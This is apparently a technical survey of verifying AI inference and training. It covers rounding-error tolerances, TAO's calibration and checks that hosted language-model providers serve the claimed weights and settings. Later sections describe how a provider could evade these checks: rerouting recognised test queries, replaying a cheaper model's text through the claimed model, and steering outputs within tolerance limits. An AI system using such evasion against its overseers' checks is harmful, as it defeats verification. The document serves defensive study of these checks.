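Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more tampering. To reduce both errors, the verifier needs more records or a measurement that better separates honest runs from tampered ones. Replaying the same record on the same chip doesn't help if the computation gives identical results on every run, because the noise is the same each time. The right threshold also depends on what follows an alarm. A 2.3% false-alarm rate may be acceptable if an alarm leads only to a closer look, but not if it leads to a penalty.

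*Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) found that a threshold of 10⁻⁶ flagged tiny differences caused by the order of operations, and recommends basing thresholds on how much error the final task can tolerate. Such thresholds suit a developer checking whether a model still works after moving to other software. They can be far too loose for a verifier, because a lower-precision version of an image classifier that uses less compute may give nearly all the same labels as the original.

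### What the verifier can compare

An elementwise check compares each number in a tensor (an array of numbers, such as a layer's output) with its counterpart. It can catch a large change to one number, but it gives honest noise many chances to cross the threshold. One layer's output for 1,000 tokens might contain 4 million numbers. If each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold in an honest run, about 98% of honest runs will fail. Relative differences are also misleading near zero, where 0.000001 and −0.000001 differ by 200%.

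The verifier can instead summarise the whole tensor. A plain average is stable, but it can hide a large change to a few numbers. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, use random numbers to summarise a matrix. Their verifier runs in a protected part of an ordinary processor and checks whether a GPU has computed U = EV correctly. It picks a secret list of random numbers, w, and computes E(Vw), which takes far less work than computing EV. It then compares the result with Uw, which reduces each row of U to a single number.

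If the entries of w come from a standard normal distribution, the chance of accepting a wrong product in one check is at most

2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where ε is the tolerance, σ is the size of the error in the worst row (the square root of the sum of its squares), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error ten times the tolerance passes one check 8% of the time, and ten checks with fresh random numbers about once in 100 billion. An error equal to the tolerance passes one check 68% of the time and ten checks 2% of the time. An error a tenth as large as the tolerance almost always passes.

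Chen and colleagues set their tolerances at twice the largest difference they had seen in honest runs. They tested each check with 1,000 honest and 1,000 corrupted results, and had no false alarms or misses. But they used a single H20 GPU, so the tests give little evidence about differences between chips. Each corruption also changed numbers by at least 0.01, and by 1% for numbers larger than 1. A 1% change is about 20 times FP16's unit roundoff.

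Final outputs are the easiest to compare, because the provider doesn't have to store or send intermediate results. However, quite different computations can produce similar outputs, and when two candidate words have nearly equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model outputs.

For training, the verifier can compare the updated weights, but it has to set the tolerance relative to the size of the update. If a weight is 0.02 and one step changes it by 0.0001, a tolerance of 1% of the weight would accept a provider that skipped the step. The Adam optimiser makes the comparison harder because its first step changes nearly every weight by about the learning rate, however small the gradient. If rounding changes a gradient from 0.000001 to −0.000001, the weight moves just as far in the opposite direction, and two honest runs differ by twice the size of the update. The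 verifier can avoid this problem by comparing the gradients before the optimiser uses them. It also has to keep the replayed segments short.

### The largest error that rounding can cause

One way to set a tolerance is to calculate the largest possible rounding error. Suppose a kernel adds n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, from left to right. Each addition multiplies its exact result by a factor 1 + δ, where δ is at most the unit roundoff u in size. The first number goes through all n − 1 additions, so in the final total it carries n − 1 of these factors. Later numbers carry fewer. The product of k factors is largest when every δ equals u, and

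(1 + u)ᵏ ≤ e^(ku) ≤ 1/(1 − ku)

as long as ku is less than 1. Subtracting 1 gives the largest relative change, usually called gamma:

γₖ = ku/(1 − ku)

If every δ is negative, the product is still at least 1 − ku, so the change is no larger in that direction. With k = n − 1, the result is

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γₖ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

The bound holds for any order of addition, because each of the n numbers goes through at most n − 1 additions. For 4,096 numbers in FP32, k is 4,095 and u is 2⁻²⁴, so γ is about 0.000244, or 0.024%.

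That percentage applies to the sum of the absolute values, which can be much larger than the result. If 4,096 numbers of size about 1 nearly cancel to a total of 0.5, the bound allows an error of 1, and the verifier would have to accept any answer between −0.5 and 1.5. Two honest results can also err in opposite directions, so the verifier has to allow twice the bound if it compares two FP32 results. It can avoid most of this doubling by computing its own result in a 64-bit format.

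### Why real errors are usually smaller

To reach the worst case, every rounding would have to be as large as possible and push the total the same way. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, treat rounding errors as independent random numbers with an average of zero. Many of them then cancel, as in a random walk, where the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. They replace γ with

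γ̃ₖ = exp(λ√k u + ku²/(1 − u)) − 1 ≈ λ√k u

where λ sets the level of confidence. With λ at 4, a product of k factors stays within the bound with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 numbers in FP32, γ̃ is about 0.0000153, which is 16 times smaller than the worst-case γ.

The 99.93% applies to one product of factors, but a sum of 4,096 numbers involves thousands of such products. Higham and Mary add up the products' chances of failure, which leaves no guarantee for the whole sum when λ is 4. Hallman and Ipsen (2022), in *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation*, track the error in the running total and get nearly the same bound for the whole sum with about the same confidence. But a layer computes millions of sums, and the verifier has to raise λ to about 7 to keep the chance of any failure among 4 million sums below one in a thousand.

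These probabilities are very cautious. In 5,000 FP32 tests on vectors of random numbers between 0 and 1, Higham and Mary found that λ = 1.02 would have been enough every time.

A more serious objection is that rounding errors don't behave like random variables, as *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) acknowledges. Higham and Mary found two cases where their bound fails. When all the numbers in a sum were equal, the same rounding error occurred many times in a row and didn't cancel. When they added 100 million non-negative products, the running total became so large that adding many of the new terms didn't change it, and after about a million terms the error outgrew the bound. Tensor Cores that cut off extra bits also violate the assumption of randomness, because this always moves a number towards zero.

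A verifier that knows the order of addition can use a tighter bound. Hallman and Ipsen show that the error depends on the height of the addition tree, which is the largest number of additions any input goes through. *Can we solve linear algebra problems at extreme scale and low precisions* (Higham, 2021) makes a similar point about sums computed in blocks. The table gives the bounds for adding 4,096 numbers, as a fraction of the sum of their absolute values.

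| Order of addition | Height of the tree | FP32, worst case | FP32, λ = 4 | BF16, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 4,095 | 0.000244 | 0.0000153 | None |
| 16 blocks of 256, then the 16 totals | 270 | 0.0000161 | 0.0000039 | None |
| Balanced tree | 12 | 0.0000007 | 0.0000008 | 0.049 |

For the balanced tree, the probabilistic bound is slightly larger than the worst-case bound and therefore useless. It helps only when the tree's height is more than λ², which is 16 here.

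### Why the bound fails in BF16

The worst-case bound requires ku to be less than 1. *Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Hallman, 2020) quotes a 2002 textbook that calls this condition "true in virtually any circumstance that might arise" in single or double precision. But in BF16, u is 1/256, so adding 4,096 numbers one by one gives a ku of about 16. The formula for γ then gives −1.07, which can't be a limit on the size of an error. The probabilistic formula gives about 1.9, which allows an error almost twice the sum of the absolute values.

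The actual error can be very large too. Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 ones, one at a time, and keeps the running total in BF16. The total reaches 256 without error. The next BF16 number is 258, so 257 is a tie and rounds back to 256. Every later addition does the same, so the final total is 256. Adding the same ones in a balanced tree gives exactly 4,096. Both kernels round correctly at every step, but no useful tolerance could cover the difference.

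GPU kernels normally avoid this by keeping the running total in FP32 and rounding to BF16 once at the end. The FP32 bound then applies to the sum, and the final rounding adds an error of at most about 0.4% of the result. Two chips can still round to neighbouring BF16 numbers, which are up to 0.8% apart, so a check on single elements has to allow at least that much difference. The verifier therefore needs to know the formats of both the running total and the output.

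### How TAO measures honest noise

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, EuroSys 2026) presents a system that combines calculated bounds with measured differences. It divides a model into 1,000 to 5,000 operations, such as matrix multiplications. If the provider's and verifier's outputs differ too much, the two parties search for the first operation where the difference exceeds that operation's threshold, much as they would search for a disputed training step. Once they agree on that operation's inputs, an honest difference can come only from the operation's own rounding.

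TAO calculates an error bound for each operation from the errors in its steps. Softmax, for example, turns scores into weights that add up to 1 by subtracting the largest score from each score, applying exp, and dividing each result by the total. If the subtraction leaves an error of 0.00001 in a score, exp turns this into a relative error of 0.001%. TAO adds the error of exp itself, then accounts for the sum and the division in the same way. It doesn't carry the bounds from one operation to the next, which would be impractical in a deep network.

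For sums, Yao and colleagues prefer the probabilistic bound with λ = 4. They call their bounds sound, but this one holds only with high probability and under assumptions about random rounding. TAO also compares the provider's result with an FP32 reference, but allows for the rounding error in only one of the two.

The measured thresholds come from running each model on 50 inputs with four types of GPU: the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100. For every operation, input and each of the six pairs of GPU types, Yao and colleagues compute the absolute and relative differences between the two outputs, element by element. They record the values of both at 22 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. They then take the largest value at each percentile over all pairs and inputs, and multiply it by a safety factor of 3.

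If the median difference for an operation never exceeded 0.000002 in the 300 comparisons, the threshold for the median is 0.000006. A provider whose median difference is 0.00001 fails the check, even if its largest difference is well within the threshold for the maximum. The median check catches small changes to many numbers, which a check on the maximum alone would miss.

For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated bounds. In Qwen3-8B, most measured differences were around 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, while most calculated bounds were around 10⁻³ to 10⁻². This gap almost disappeared for the image classifier ResNet-152, where both were around 10⁻⁵. Tighter thresholds also left less room for the attacks that Yao and colleagues tried.

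Yao and colleagues found no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. This is encouraging, but it is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, a verifier who replays 300 honest records has a 59% chance of at least one false alarm. The result was the same at one, two and three times a base threshold. Yao and colleagues use the same symbol for this multiplier and for their safety factor of 3, so it isn't clear whether the base threshold already includes the safety factor.

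The average difference between GPUs stayed nearly constant from the first operation to the last, apart from some local spikes, so a verifier can check a late layer about as strictly as an early one. This result is for a single pass through the network and may not hold for many training steps or a long generated answer.

Small differences can still change which of two tokens is chosen. Yao and colleagues suggest that the parties agree in advance on a rule for near ties, such as taking whichever token comes first in a fixed order. But the parties need a limit for what counts as a near tie. If the limit is 0.01 and the two GPUs compute gaps of 0.0099 and 0.0101, only one applies the rule, and they may still choose different tokens.

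All of these results come from FP32 arithmetic with TF32, a faster but less precise Tensor Core format, turned off. Turning on the deterministic settings added only 0.3% to the latency of Qwen3-8B, but a provider that normally uses BF16 would lose far more speed by switching to FP32. Thresholds for BF16 would have to be much wider.

### What calibration takes for granted

Calibration works only if the inputs are typical of what the provider will process. If inputs come at random from the same source, a new one has a 1 in 51 chance of producing a larger value than all 50 earlier inputs on any given measure. TAO uses 44 measures for each of thousands of operations, so without a safety margin many honest runs would probably exceed a threshold somewhere. The factor of 3 is a judgement, not a calculated value. It may be too small for computer code, rare languages or very long prompts if the calibration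 inputs didn't include them.

Yao and colleagues tested whether 50 inputs were enough by checking how much their estimates changed as they added more. For 90% of operations, the estimates changed by no more than 5% over the last ten inputs. But these estimates were medians of the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles, while the thresholds use the largest value seen. A maximum needs many more inputs to settle than a median does, especially at the 99th and 100th percentiles, so the test is weak evidence that 50 inputs are enough to set the thresholds.

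The list of chips and kernels has to be complete. TAO's four GPU types are all from NVIDIA, and other vendors' chips can round differently. Calibration should also cover the batch sizes and prompt chunks the server uses.

Using the largest difference across all pairs of chips makes the threshold simple to use but looser than necessary. If an RTX 4090 and an A100 differ by up to 10 units while two H100s match exactly, the provider still gets a tolerance of 30 units when both it and the verifier use H100s. A separate threshold for each pair would be tighter, but the verifier would have to be sure which chip the provider had used. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 6 with four types of chip to 45 with ten.

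The differences also have to be measured honestly. In TAO, the model's owner publishes the thresholds and commits to them. If the owner also runs the model, it has a reason to make them too loose, for instance by including a lower-precision kernel in the measurements. A single inflated measurement can loosen a threshold, because the threshold depends on the largest difference measured. A faulty GPU could also inflate a measurement by accident. The verifier should therefore get the calibration inputs and results, and repeat the measurements on its own chips.

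### When a new GPU or software release arrives

A new chip or library can push honest results past the old thresholds, a problem Yao and colleagues call calibration churn. They suggest keeping a list of approved configurations and calibrating each one. If an unlisted configuration causes a harmless difference, the parties settle the dispute and then update the thresholds. Yao and colleagues treat changes such as fast-math settings or lower-precision weights as a different computation, which the provider has to declare and calibrate separately.

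Updating the thresholds after a dispute is too late for the provider that triggered it. Announcing a new release before using it is safer, because the verifier can then run the calibration inputs on the new configuration and compare the results with those stored from old ones. The new thresholds should apply only to records made with that release. If the verifier keeps one set of thresholds and raises it whenever a new configuration is noisier, the tolerance can only grow.

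The calculated bounds are useful while measurements are missing because they don't depend on a particular chip. If a result exceeds the worst-case bound, no chip that follows the assumed rounding rules could have produced it by rounding alone. A result between the old measured threshold and the calculated bound could come from either a new kernel or tampering. To find out which, the verifier can rerun the disputed operation on the same chip and software release, where a kernel that is deterministic from run to run should give identical bits.

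## Checking that a provider served the claimed model

A customer of a hosted language model can't see whether the provider ran the advertised weights and number format with the requested sampling settings. The main sampling setting is the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

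Providers can serve a model incorrectly without meaning to. *DiFR* cites two cases from 2025. Moonshot AI checked other companies that served its open model Kimi K2 and found that some scored only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version on a rough measure of tool calls (requests to run an outside program). At Anthropic, a bug that kept models from selecting their most likely tokens took weeks to discover. The models sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, or made obvious syntax errors in code.

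Providers can also deliberately change what they serve. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to do this: storing the weights or the KV cache in fewer bits, removing some of the weights, or adding hidden instructions that promote the provider's commercial interests.

A verifier can check every token of an answer if it has the model's weights and the provider's random seed. If it has only the answers, it has to compare statistics over many of them.

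### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

vLLM samples by adding a random number to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total. Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, has the provider and verifier use the same seed, so both add the same random numbers. If the provider ran the right model with the right settings, the two can then disagree only because of small differences in the logits.

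The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in one prefill pass, which often processes three to five times as many tokens a second as generation does. At each position it computes a total for every token i:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the logit, T the temperature and gᵢ the random number. The score for the provider's token p is

score = z_v − z_p

where v is the token with the verifier's highest total. Suppose there are only three possible tokens and the temperature is 1:

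| Token | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if the provider sent it | Probability without the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | 0.3 | 12.3 | 0 | 60% |
| B | 11.5 | 0.7 | 12.2 | 0.1 | 37% |
| C | 9.0 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 2.2 | 3% |

The verifier would have chosen A. An honest provider might send B, because a shift of slightly more than 0.1 between the two logits would reverse their order. For the provider to send C, its logits would have to differ from the verifier's by more than 2.2, which rounding is very unlikely to cause. Without the seed, the verifier would know only that the model picks B about a third of the time and C occasionally, so neither would look wrong.

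If the sampling settings should have excluded the provider's token, the score is infinite. The verifier caps all scores so that a few odd tokens can't dominate the result. It then averages the scores over a batch of tokens and compares this average with the averages from honest runs.

*DiFR* tests this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each configuration generated roughly 400,000 to 800,000 tokens from 2,000 prompts. The honest configurations varied the GPU type (A100 or H200), the number of GPUs (one or four) and the inference program. Each dishonest configuration made one change, such as compressing the weights to 4 bits.

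The paper reports that the provider and verifier chose the same token over 98% of the time when they used the same seed. The rate was about 99% for the two smaller models. But even a 4-bit model matched the verifier's token at 92% or 93% of positions, because most tokens in a text are easy to predict. One matching token is therefore almost no evidence that the provider served the claimed model, and the verifier needs many.

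The usual measure of such a test is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On the mixture-of-experts model, Token-DiFR reached an AUC of 0.9993 for 4-bit weights with batches of 300 tokens, the basis for the abstract's claim of "AUC > 0.999 within 300 output tokens". This figure averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms. The table gives a stricter version that counts only thresholds at which fewer than 1% of honest batches fail.

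| Change to the mixture-of-experts model | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

A verifier that wants few false alarms should therefore plan on about 1,000 tokens to catch 4-bit weights in this model, and up to 10,000 for an 8-bit cache. It couldn't detect the small temperature change at all with this score.

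### When honest machines disagree

The temperature change was hard to detect because honest runs of the mixture-of-experts model differed so much. When the provider and verifier both used vLLM on one H200, their tokens matched 99.9% of the time. The match fell to 97% when the provider used one A100, and to 95% when it used Hugging Face's inference program. *DiFR* doesn't establish whether the model's expert routing or the software causes this. When the verifier compared only runs on its own H200 set-up, it detected every change in the table, including the temperature change, within a few thousand tokens.

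The honest A100 runs had an average score of 0.02 before capping, the same as H200 runs with an 8-bit cache. A verifier using only this average would either reject the honest A100 runs or accept the runs with the 8-bit cache. Capping probably helps here because the A100's average came from a few very large gaps, while the 8-bit cache caused fewer extreme ones.

The experimenters left the Hugging Face runs out of their main comparison because those runs produced gaps similar to those from an 8-bit cache. When they included the runs, the 8-bit cache became hard to detect. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it makes the published detection rates depend partly on a judgement about which implementations count as honest.

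Rare faults need a different summary of the same scores. One test simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the logits and picked one of the top two candidates at random. On the mixture-of-experts model, the verifier could not detect the bug from the average score, but it detected the bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens when it set all but the most extreme scores to zero. *DiFR* recommends running several such summaries in parallel, since they all use the same replay.

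### Why the seed matters

A verifier without the seed can still compute the cross-entropy of the provider's tokens, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the verifier's model assigns to each token. Compressing the weights to 4 bits raises the cross-entropy slightly, because the compressed model more often picks tokens that are unlikely under the original.

But the provider can hide this by lowering the temperature, which makes the model pick likely tokens more often. In *DiFR*'s test on Llama-3.1-8B, adjusting the temperature until the cross-entropy matched the honest value made the cross-entropy detector little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still worked, because to evade it the provider has to match particular tokens, not just an average.

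Token-DiFR requires the provider to accept a seed with each request and publish how its sampler turns the seed into random numbers. If the provider uses speculative decoding, it also has to record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement for a rejected draft, or an extra token after a fully accepted draft. *DiFR* proposes a check for speculative decoding but doesn't test it. The verifier also needs the model's weights, so customers can't use the method on a closed model, but the developer could use it to look for bugs in its own service.

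At a temperature of zero, a provider has no random numbers to share, so anyone with the weights of an open model can test the provider today. In November 2025, *DiFR* tested five companies that served Llama-3.1-8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score was close to that of an uncompressed model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores.

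A high score didn't necessarily mean a worse model. Cerebras and DeepInfra both used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The verifier and provider therefore have to agree on both the weights and the exact text that enters the model. A dishonest provider could also serve the full model at a temperature of zero and a cheaper one at every other setting.

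### Comparing compressed activations

Tokens are coarse evidence, because different logits can lead to the same token. The activations differ even then, so a verifier can learn more from each position if the provider records some of them. The last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B take 8,192 bytes per token, which is too much to keep for every answer.

TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest activations from the last layer, once every 32 tokens. Large values are the most reproducible. Near-zero values often result from large numbers cancelling, so a small rounding difference can change them completely. Ong and colleagues compared activations from generation and replay for 2,000 prompts. The exponent bits were identical 99% of the time among the 64 largest values and 91% of the time among all 4,096.

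The provider has to record each large value and its position. TOPLOC saves space by storing a polynomial that passes through all the points given by these positions and values. For example, if position 2 has the value 5 and position 4 has the value 9, both points lie on the line y = 2x + 1, so the provider stores only the numbers 2 and 1. A verifier whose own largest values are at positions 2 and 4 puts those positions into the formula and gets 5 and 9 back. TOPLOC uses whole-number arithmetic with remainders, so rounding doesn't affect the polynomial itself. For 128 points, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each, and the full record is 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.

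The verifier replays the answer in prefill and compares its own 128 largest values with those from the polynomial. In BF16, Ong and colleagues accept a record if no more than 38 exponents differ and the digits of the remaining values are close. The table compares this limit with their results.

| What differed between provider and verifier | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPU type or number of GPUs (honest) | 20 at most |
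| Attention kernel (honest) | 28 at most |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | 67 at least |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | 95 at least |
| A different model | 125 at least |

These tests produced no false alarms or misses, but Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and BF16 inference, and they expect slight fine-tuning or a minor change to the prompt to be much harder to detect. They also warn that a customer could search for prompts that make an honest provider fail the check, for instance by causing many cancellations early in the calculation.

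Activation-DiFR instead compresses the activations with a random matrix, which the provider and verifier each generate from a shared seed. Each multiplies its activations by the matrix, turning thousands of numbers into, say, eight. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such random projections approximately preserve distances, so if the two original lists of activations are close, the short lists will usually be close too.

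On the mixture-of-experts model, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens, and an 8-bit cache almost perfectly from 16 tokens. Detecting the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 required storing 0.28 bytes of evidence per token when the provider and verifier both used H200s, compared with 0.56 for TOPLOC. When the provider used an A100 and the verifier an H200, the hardware mismatch raised the requirement to 7.25 bytes for Activation-DiFR and 32 for TOPLOC, or about 26 and 57 times as much.

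### A matching text that the model didn't write

Matching activations show that the claimed model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. A dishonest provider could generate the answer with a smaller model, run it through the claimed model in prefill, and hand over the activations from that pass. The verifier would repeat the same prefill and find a perfect match. The same trick works for a text that a person wrote or edited.

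*DiFR* argues that this removes the incentive to cheat, because the provider still has to run the correct model and pay for the same computation and memory. That seems too strong, since prefill is much cheaper than generation. Suppose the large model costs 1 unit per token in generation and 0.25 units in prefill, while the small model costs 0.1 units per token in generation. A provider that generates the answer with the small model and then runs the large model over it in prefill spends 0.35 units per token, but charges as if it had spent 1. Ong and colleagues say TOPLOC can't detect this cheat.

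The verifier can close the gap by also checking the sampling. With a shared seed, the small model would often choose a different token from the one determined by the large model's logits and the random numbers, and Token-DiFR would detect this over enough tokens. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a language model on answers generated by computers it didn't control, combined TOPLOC with separate checks on the sampling and the data. Its verifiers could check records up to 100 times faster than those computers generated the answers.

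### Tests that need only the answers

Many customers see only the text a provider returns, not the seed or activations. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether a set of the provider's answers and a set from a trusted copy of the model could come from the same distribution.

They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt as the share of positions where both have the same token. The distance between the two sets is

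distance = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the provider's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the averages within the sets are 0.40 and 0.44, and the average between them is 0.36, the distance is 0.12. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be near zero. To find out how large a distance can arise by chance, the verifier repeatedly draws two sets from the trusted model and measures the distance between them.

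In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each the first 100 or so characters of a Wikipedia text, with 10 answers per prompt from each side and up to 50 tokens per answer. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It did much worse at distinguishing FP16 from full precision, because switching between them barely alters the token probabilities and 250 answers are too few to detect such a small shift.

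Replacing the whole model is easier to detect. The test detected every swap between unrelated models, even when it compared characters instead of tokens, but it detected some swaps within the Llama family only about 75% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, including when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts were ordinary prose.

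In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama services from nine companies and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each test cost less than a dollar. The results are too old to be strong evidence about what the same companies serve now.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test, along with a separate method for identifying models from their answers, to three unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. At one service, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both failed the test on two sets of exam questions. According to the paper, passing would not have certified a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

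*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*

"Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test" (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. The verifier runs its own copy of the model to produce about 100 more answers to the same prompt. It scores each answer by how highly its copy ranks the tokens, then finds where the provider's score falls among its own. If the provider runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall at any position. If the provider's scores keep falling near one end over many prompts, the models differ.

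According to *DiFR*, the rank-based test can't reliably distinguish 8-bit weights from uncompressed ones. The test also works only for models that the verifier can run, which rules out most commercial models.

### Asking for random numbers

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) describes IRIS, a method that needs only text from the provider and from a trusted source of the claimed model. IRIS prompts a model for short random strings, such as a series of coin flips or digits. Language models are bad at producing these, and in characteristic ways. One might avoid repeating a digit, for instance, while another starts too often with 7. A classifier learns these patterns from labelled answers and estimates the probability that a new answer came from the claimed model.

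The method can also detect a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. The verifier sets a threshold and counts the answers that look unusual for the claimed model. If the claimed model gives such answers 2% of the time, the substitute 62% and the provider 20%, then the share of substituted requests is

(0.20 − 0.02) / (0.62 − 0.02) = 0.30

Zhang and colleagues simulated this by mixing answers from 17 models accessed through OpenRouter. When 30% of answers came from a substitute, the test detected the substitution with 80 queries 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. This average covers only 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The other 54 were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related, and a cheaper model from the same family is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money.

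The number of queries needed to detect a substitute model depends on how much its answers differ from the claimed model's. If the substitute often gives answers that the claimed model almost never gives, halving the share of substituted requests roughly doubles the number of queries needed. If the two models' answers overlap heavily, halving the share quadruples it.

Zhang and colleagues also used IRIS to compare providers that served the same open model, and detected a difference in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to compression and different kernels. If almost every pair of providers differs, a detected difference is weak evidence of cheating by itself. The verifier would still have to find out what had changed and whether the provider had disclosed it.

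IRIS ignores changes in temperature on the grounds that a provider that charges by the token gains nothing from them. That makes sense for detecting fraud, but a customer who wants to know whether the provider applied the requested settings needs another test.

### When the provider recognises a test

All the output-only tests assume that the provider treats test queries like any others. A request for 16 random bits, repeated 80 times, doesn't look like ordinary traffic, and neither do ten copies of the same Wikipedia fragment. A provider that recognises these queries can send them to the full model and everything else to a cheaper one. The verifier then sees only answers from the full model, however many queries it sends.

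The rank-based test is harder for a provider to detect because it doesn't have to repeat a prompt. Even so, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* reports no trials against a provider that knows the method, and suggests that such a provider could reroute the prompts most likely to expose the substitution. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study in which fine-tuning a weaker model let it pass as a stronger one in fingerprint tests.

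A customer can make a test harder to recognize by using its own everyday prompts, which Gao and colleagues designed their test to allow. Such prompts also help detect hidden instructions that apply only to certain subjects. An instruction to advertise vitamins in answers about health might have no visible effect on a test that asks the model to continue encyclopedia articles.

Methods that replay recorded answers are harder to cheat, because the verifier sends no test queries and instead picks ordinary requests at random after they have been answered. The provider must also be unable to influence the seed, since it could otherwise try several and keep whichever suited it best.

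| Method | Access | Cost | Evidence | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, sampling code and a shared seed | One prefill pass; no extra data per token | Little per token: about 1,000 tokens for 4-bit weights and up to 10,000 for an 8-bit cache | Small temperature changes when honest machines vary; untested with speculative decoding |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights and the provider's compressed activations | One prefill pass; from under 1 to about 30 bytes per token | A lot per token: 2 to 4 tokens for 4-bit weights, about 16 for an 8-bit cache | Whether the model wrote the text |
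| TOPLOC | The same as Activation-DiFR | One prefill pass; about 8 bytes per token | One record per 32 tokens separates different models and the altered prompts tested | Whether the model wrote the text; 8-bit inference; slight fine-tuning |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from the provider and a trusted copy | 250 answers from each; under a dollar in 2024 | Little per token: up to 12,500 provider tokens for 77% median power | FP16 against full precision; recognised prompts |
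| Rank-based test | Answers from the provider and a model the verifier can run | About 100 local answers per prompt | One rank per answer, so it needs many prompts | 8-bit weights; rerouted prompts |
| IRIS | Text from the provider and labelled text from known models | 80 short queries in the main test | 85% average power when a distinguishable substitute answers 30% of requests | Close relatives of the claimed model; temperature; recognised queries |

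## What can be hidden inside a tolerance

A verifier that uses a tolerance accepts any difference that an honest provider's hardware could have produced. Ordinary hardware noise isn't chosen to move the model's output in a particular direction, so most of its effects cancel before they reach the output. But a dishonest provider can choose deviations within the tolerance that all push the output the same way.

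Suppose 10,000 intermediate values can each shift the gap between two logits by 0.001. The total shift is typically about 0.1 if the signs are random, but it is 10 if the provider makes them all the same, which is enough to replace an almost certain token. A check on the size of each difference gives the same result in both cases. TAO's thresholds have this weakness because they apply to absolute values.

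A provider could use the room inside a tolerance in four ways:

- It can change intermediate values while the model processes a request, to steer that one answer.
- It can change the weights during training, which affects every later answer.
- It can run a cheaper computation and let the tolerance cover the lost accuracy.
- It can hide information in the output by choosing among tokens that would all pass.

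### Steering an answer under TAO's limits

Yao and colleagues tested whether a provider could force a wrong answer without exceeding TAO's limits. Their simulated provider knew the model, the input and every threshold. It could add small changes to the results of operations inside the network but couldn't alter the weights, because the model's owner had committed to them. A search program adjusted the changes to raise the logit of a chosen wrong answer and cut back any change that went over its limit.

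For each input, they divided the possible wrong answers into five groups by how close their logits were to the highest logit, then picked one target at random from each group. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Where the groups differed, it gives the lowest and highest group rates.

| Limit on each operation | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
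| Measured thresholds, three times as wide | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated bounds, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Calculated bounds, worst case | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 2.4% as the highest attack success rate under calculated bounds, but that figure applies only to the probabilistic bounds. Under worst-case bounds, 58.6% of attacks on BERT-large succeeded in the closest group. If a disputed result falls within the calculated bound, TAO has a committee rerun the operation and vote using the measured thresholds, which works as long as most members are honest.

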